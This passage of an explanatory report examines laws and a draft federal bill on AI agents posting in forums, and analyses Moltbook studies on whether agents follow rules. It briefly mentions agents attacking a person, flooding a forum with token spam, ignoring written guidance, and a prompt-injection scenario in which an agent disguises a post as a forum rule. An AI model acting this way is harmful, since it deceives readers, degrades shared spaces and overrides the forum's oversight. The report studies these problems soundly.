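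An undisclosed agent in the high street thread would probably not break this law, because the two councillors' upcoming vote isn't an election. If the council put the lane to a public ballot, the law could apply, although a prosecutor would still have to prove intent to deceive. If Ben and his agent both post from the same account, he could also argue that it isn't a bot, since the law covers only accounts whose posts are all or substantially all automated. The law doesn't require the agent to name its principal, and it places no duty on the forum.

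A newer California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it is AI. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The law protects a chatbot's own users, so it doesn't help people who read an agent's posts in a public forum.

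From January 2027, another California law will require large platforms to detect data about the origin of content and display it when the content carries it. The law requires AI companies to build these disclosures only into images, video and audio, so typed posts will seldom carry any.

### A proposed federal duty to the user

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents. It would give people a right to have an agent act for them on large platforms. The firm reported that month that the bill was pending in the Senate's commerce committee.

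The June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, so the town forum would be far too small to qualify. On a large platform, users could have an agent manage their "user-generated content", which would include posts in an argument. The agent would connect through a special interface, and its provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

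The draft counts a person who runs an agent for themselves as a provider, so Ana would have to register too. The announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), calls the list a registry "for trusted AI agents". But the draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own word at first, and gives the agency 180 days to evaluate the registration.

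The draft then lists six duties for agents, all concerned with the user. An agent must protect the user's data and not exploit it commercially, avoid harming the user or acting against the user's wishes, act with reasonable care, keep records the user can see, and not pass on its authority without permission. Users can't waive these duties. The duties would help Ben if the company behind his agent secretly favoured a parking firm, but they would not have helped Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him was not his.

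None of the six duties requires the agent to tell readers that it is an AI or to disclose its human ownership. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, people could use listed software to establish human ownership of agents on social media. A platform might use that information to label posts.

The bill might also weaken rules that admit only humans. Under the draft, a platform may refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, it repeatedly facilitates fraud, its user has dismissed it, or it fails reasonable privacy and security standards. A preference for human conversation isn't a listed reason. A very large platform might therefore have to let agents post wherever their users can, though it could argue that a ban on AI-written comments applies equally to users and their agents.

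An agent could avoid the special interface by controlling a person's browser and using a site as if it were that person. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address such agents. The bill also leaves open who is liable when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

| Law or bill | Who must disclose | To whom | Does it cover an agent's forum post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, interactive systems | The agent's provider | People who interact with it | Yes, on the Commission's reading, if people can reply |
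| EU, public-interest text | A business or other professional deployer | The reading public | Yes, unless somebody reviews the post and takes responsibility for it |
| California, bots | The person using the bot | People in California it addresses | Only for deception aimed at a sale or an election |
| California, companion chatbots | The chatbot's operator | Its users | Generally not |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | The agent's provider | The FTC | On large platforms, but the listed duties protect the user, not readers |

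### What happened when Moltbook changed its rules

The best evidence on whether agents follow written rules comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who studied six changes to Moltbook's instructions. In most cases they compared the seven days before a change with the seven days after it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
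| February 5 | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts that got any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent |
| February 8 | In its first 24 hours, an agent may make 3 posts, write 20 comments and create 1 community | First-day actions fell by 88 percent |
| February 14 | A written ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Such posts fell by 83 percent |
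| February 25 | A maths puzzle before a post appears, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose by 160 percent, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 percent |
| About March 1 | A new checklist | Posts fell by 48 percent |

The team concludes that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, but the figures support this much less strongly than the team suggests. The conclusion is still plausible, since an agent can't publish a fourth post if the server refuses it.

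After the forum capped new agents at three posts and 20 comments on their first day, their average first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 to 3.57, so all other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4. The comment cap doesn't explain an average below one unless a few agents had been writing nearly all the comments, which the existing limit of 100 a day should have prevented. The average number of posts also stayed above the new cap, so either the software didn't enforce that cap on everyone or the researchers and the forum measured an agent's first day differently.

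A change in who was joining better explains much of the fall. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 posts from the token-trading scheme on February 9, the day after the caps arrived, or 96 percent of that day's posts. In the Passau comparison, the number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629. Accounts created to mint tokens would post but have no reason to comment. Comments also fell across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million a day in early February to fewer than 10,000 about a week later, although the caps applied only to newcomers.

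The ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Daily cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell from 24,055 to 4,167, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. These figures imply that the community's total fell from about 59,400 posts a day to about 11,700, and that posts on other subjects, which the ban didn't cover, fell by about 79 percent. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day, so the ban accounts for perhaps 900 of the daily decline.

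Zerhoudi and colleagues class this ban as a content filter, and therefore a hard constraint. But the rule they quote is a sentence in the skill file that begins "Do NOT post". If no software enforced it, the rule was soft guidance, and the small fall in share is what one would expect from an instruction that many agents never took into account.

It is unclear whether the verification puzzle worked. The share of spam nearly doubled after the forum introduced it, but the forum loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, which could have drawn in more promotion. The puzzle was also meant to keep posts out of public view until an agent solved it. The share of posts that passed fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent, but the total number of posts more than doubled, so verified posts rose from about 7,300 a day before the change to 8,700 after it. If the unverified posts stayed hidden,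 visitors saw only about a fifth more posts. Whether they saw more spam depends on how much of it passed the puzzle, which the team doesn't report.

The 48 percent fall in posting in March followed a new line in the checklist, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." That line may well explain part of the fall, but a surge that was ending anyway would produce the same numbers. Posting had jumped from about 12,200 a day to over 30,000 in late February, and the new level of 17,616 was still higher than before the jump. The researchers also split their data at March 5, when the archive first captured the new checklist, so some of the days they counted as "before" probably came after the change.

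Each of the six changes also came within a week of at least one other, so its before or after period overlaps with the effects of another change. No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison.

Moltbook could fix this easily, because its agents fetch their checklist from its server. It could send a new version to a random half of the agents and the old version to the rest, then compare the two groups over the same days. A sudden influx of tokens or newcomers would affect both groups equally. The town forum could test its own rules the same way before relying on them.

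### Why a step works better than advice

In its files, Moltbook advised agents to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers. Few seem to have done so. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3 percent had no upvotes and only 1,084 had a downvote. Agents didn't keep to communities' subjects either. Among the 863 communities with at least ten posts, 92.5 percent contained nearly every topic in similar proportions, and the one called "travel" had no posts about travel.

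One explanation is that each heartbeat puts the steps of Moltbook's checklist in the model's context when it decides what to do, while advice in a reference file, which the agent may have read weeks ago, might not be there. A step also specifies an action and when to take it, such as checking the feed now. To follow "upvote good posts", an agent has to notice by itself that a post is good and that it could vote.

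The March checklist tests this explanation, with mixed results. Its new top priority, checking for replies, did not bring authors back to their threads. The checklist also included an instruction to upvote every post or comment the agent enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, which Zerhoudi and colleagues count as a response to the instruction. But the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent, even though the same instruction covered both. Four days of data show at most that putting a request on the checklist doesn't guarantee that agents carry it out.

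A forum can apply a rule to agents in three ways. Its server can enforce the rule, for example by refusing a sixth reply whatever the model writes. The forum can also make the rule a checklist step, which reaches the model each time but depends on the model to carry it out. Or it can put advice in a file, which may not reach the model. For disclosure, the forum's software can label every post, so the forum doesn't depend on the agent to add a label. The European Commission likewise expects providers of unpredictable agents to build disclosure into the architecture as well as the instructions.

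A forum could show agents its rules beside every thread, but an agent that follows any instruction on the page is open to prompt injection, because Ben's agent could disguise a post as a forum rule. The town could instead publish a short, fixed list of rules for Ana to approve once, and enforce the important ones on its own server.

### When agents object to other agents

Agents might also enforce norms on each other, as people on forums often do. Feng and colleagues looked for this during the token-trading flood. They searched 160 communities unrelated to tokens and found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language, of which 305 were complaints. The team classed 217 complaints as strong, such as one protesting "zero actual conversations", and 88 as soft, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a data format that the token posts used).

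Complaints also appeared in communities that the spam had not reached. Of the 30 affected communities that discussed the scheme, 21 had at least one complaint, as did 30 of the 60 unaffected communities that discussed it. Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents enforcing norms across community boundaries.

The complaints show that some agents wrote as if flooding a forum were wrong, but enforcement would also require some consequence for the offender. The scheme produced nearly 600,000 posts, or about 2,000 for every complaint, and the complaints were separate posts, so a minting script could run without reading them. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined votes and moderation and found no evidence that agents enforce community norms. Both findings can be true because agents can complain about spam without ever downvoting it.

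It is also doubtful how far Moltbook's communities had norms of their own. Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for recurring patterns of posts, and it found a clear norm in 130 of 189 communities. But some of the patterns it labelled as norms were the token posts, in which thousands of accounts repeated a command that other agents complained about as spam. A pattern is usually called a norm only if members regard it as right, and similar wording doesn't show that they do.

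In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied a different kind of objection, warnings against risky instructions. An agent that reads "run this command" may do it, so a warning from another agent could prevent damage. They searched 39,026 posts for words such as "run", "must" and "how to", and classed 18.4 percent as likely to prompt action. Replies to these posts contained warnings more often than replies to other posts did, and insults were rare in both groups of replies.

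The word lists make this hard to interpret. One instructional word was enough to put a post in the risky group, so a harmless question such as "What should I read next?" would count. A reply counted as a warning if it contained a term such as "unsafe" or "risky". If a post advised agents to stop using an unsafe password and a reply agreed that such passwords were risky, the method could record a risky instruction and a warning against it. Manik and Wang acknowledge that their method misses context and that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction. Their data also include only 5,712 comments, so most of the posts have no reply to examine.

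Objections could still be useful on the town forum if they reached someone who could act. If Ana's agent noticed that seven accounts had posted the same invented figure, a public complaint would make the thread longer, but a report to a moderator with links to the posts could get them removed. The forum would have to limit reports as it limits replies, because Ben's agent could otherwise report everything Ana's agent writes. It should also require each report to identify the rule and the post, so a moderator can check the complaint without trusting the agent that made it.
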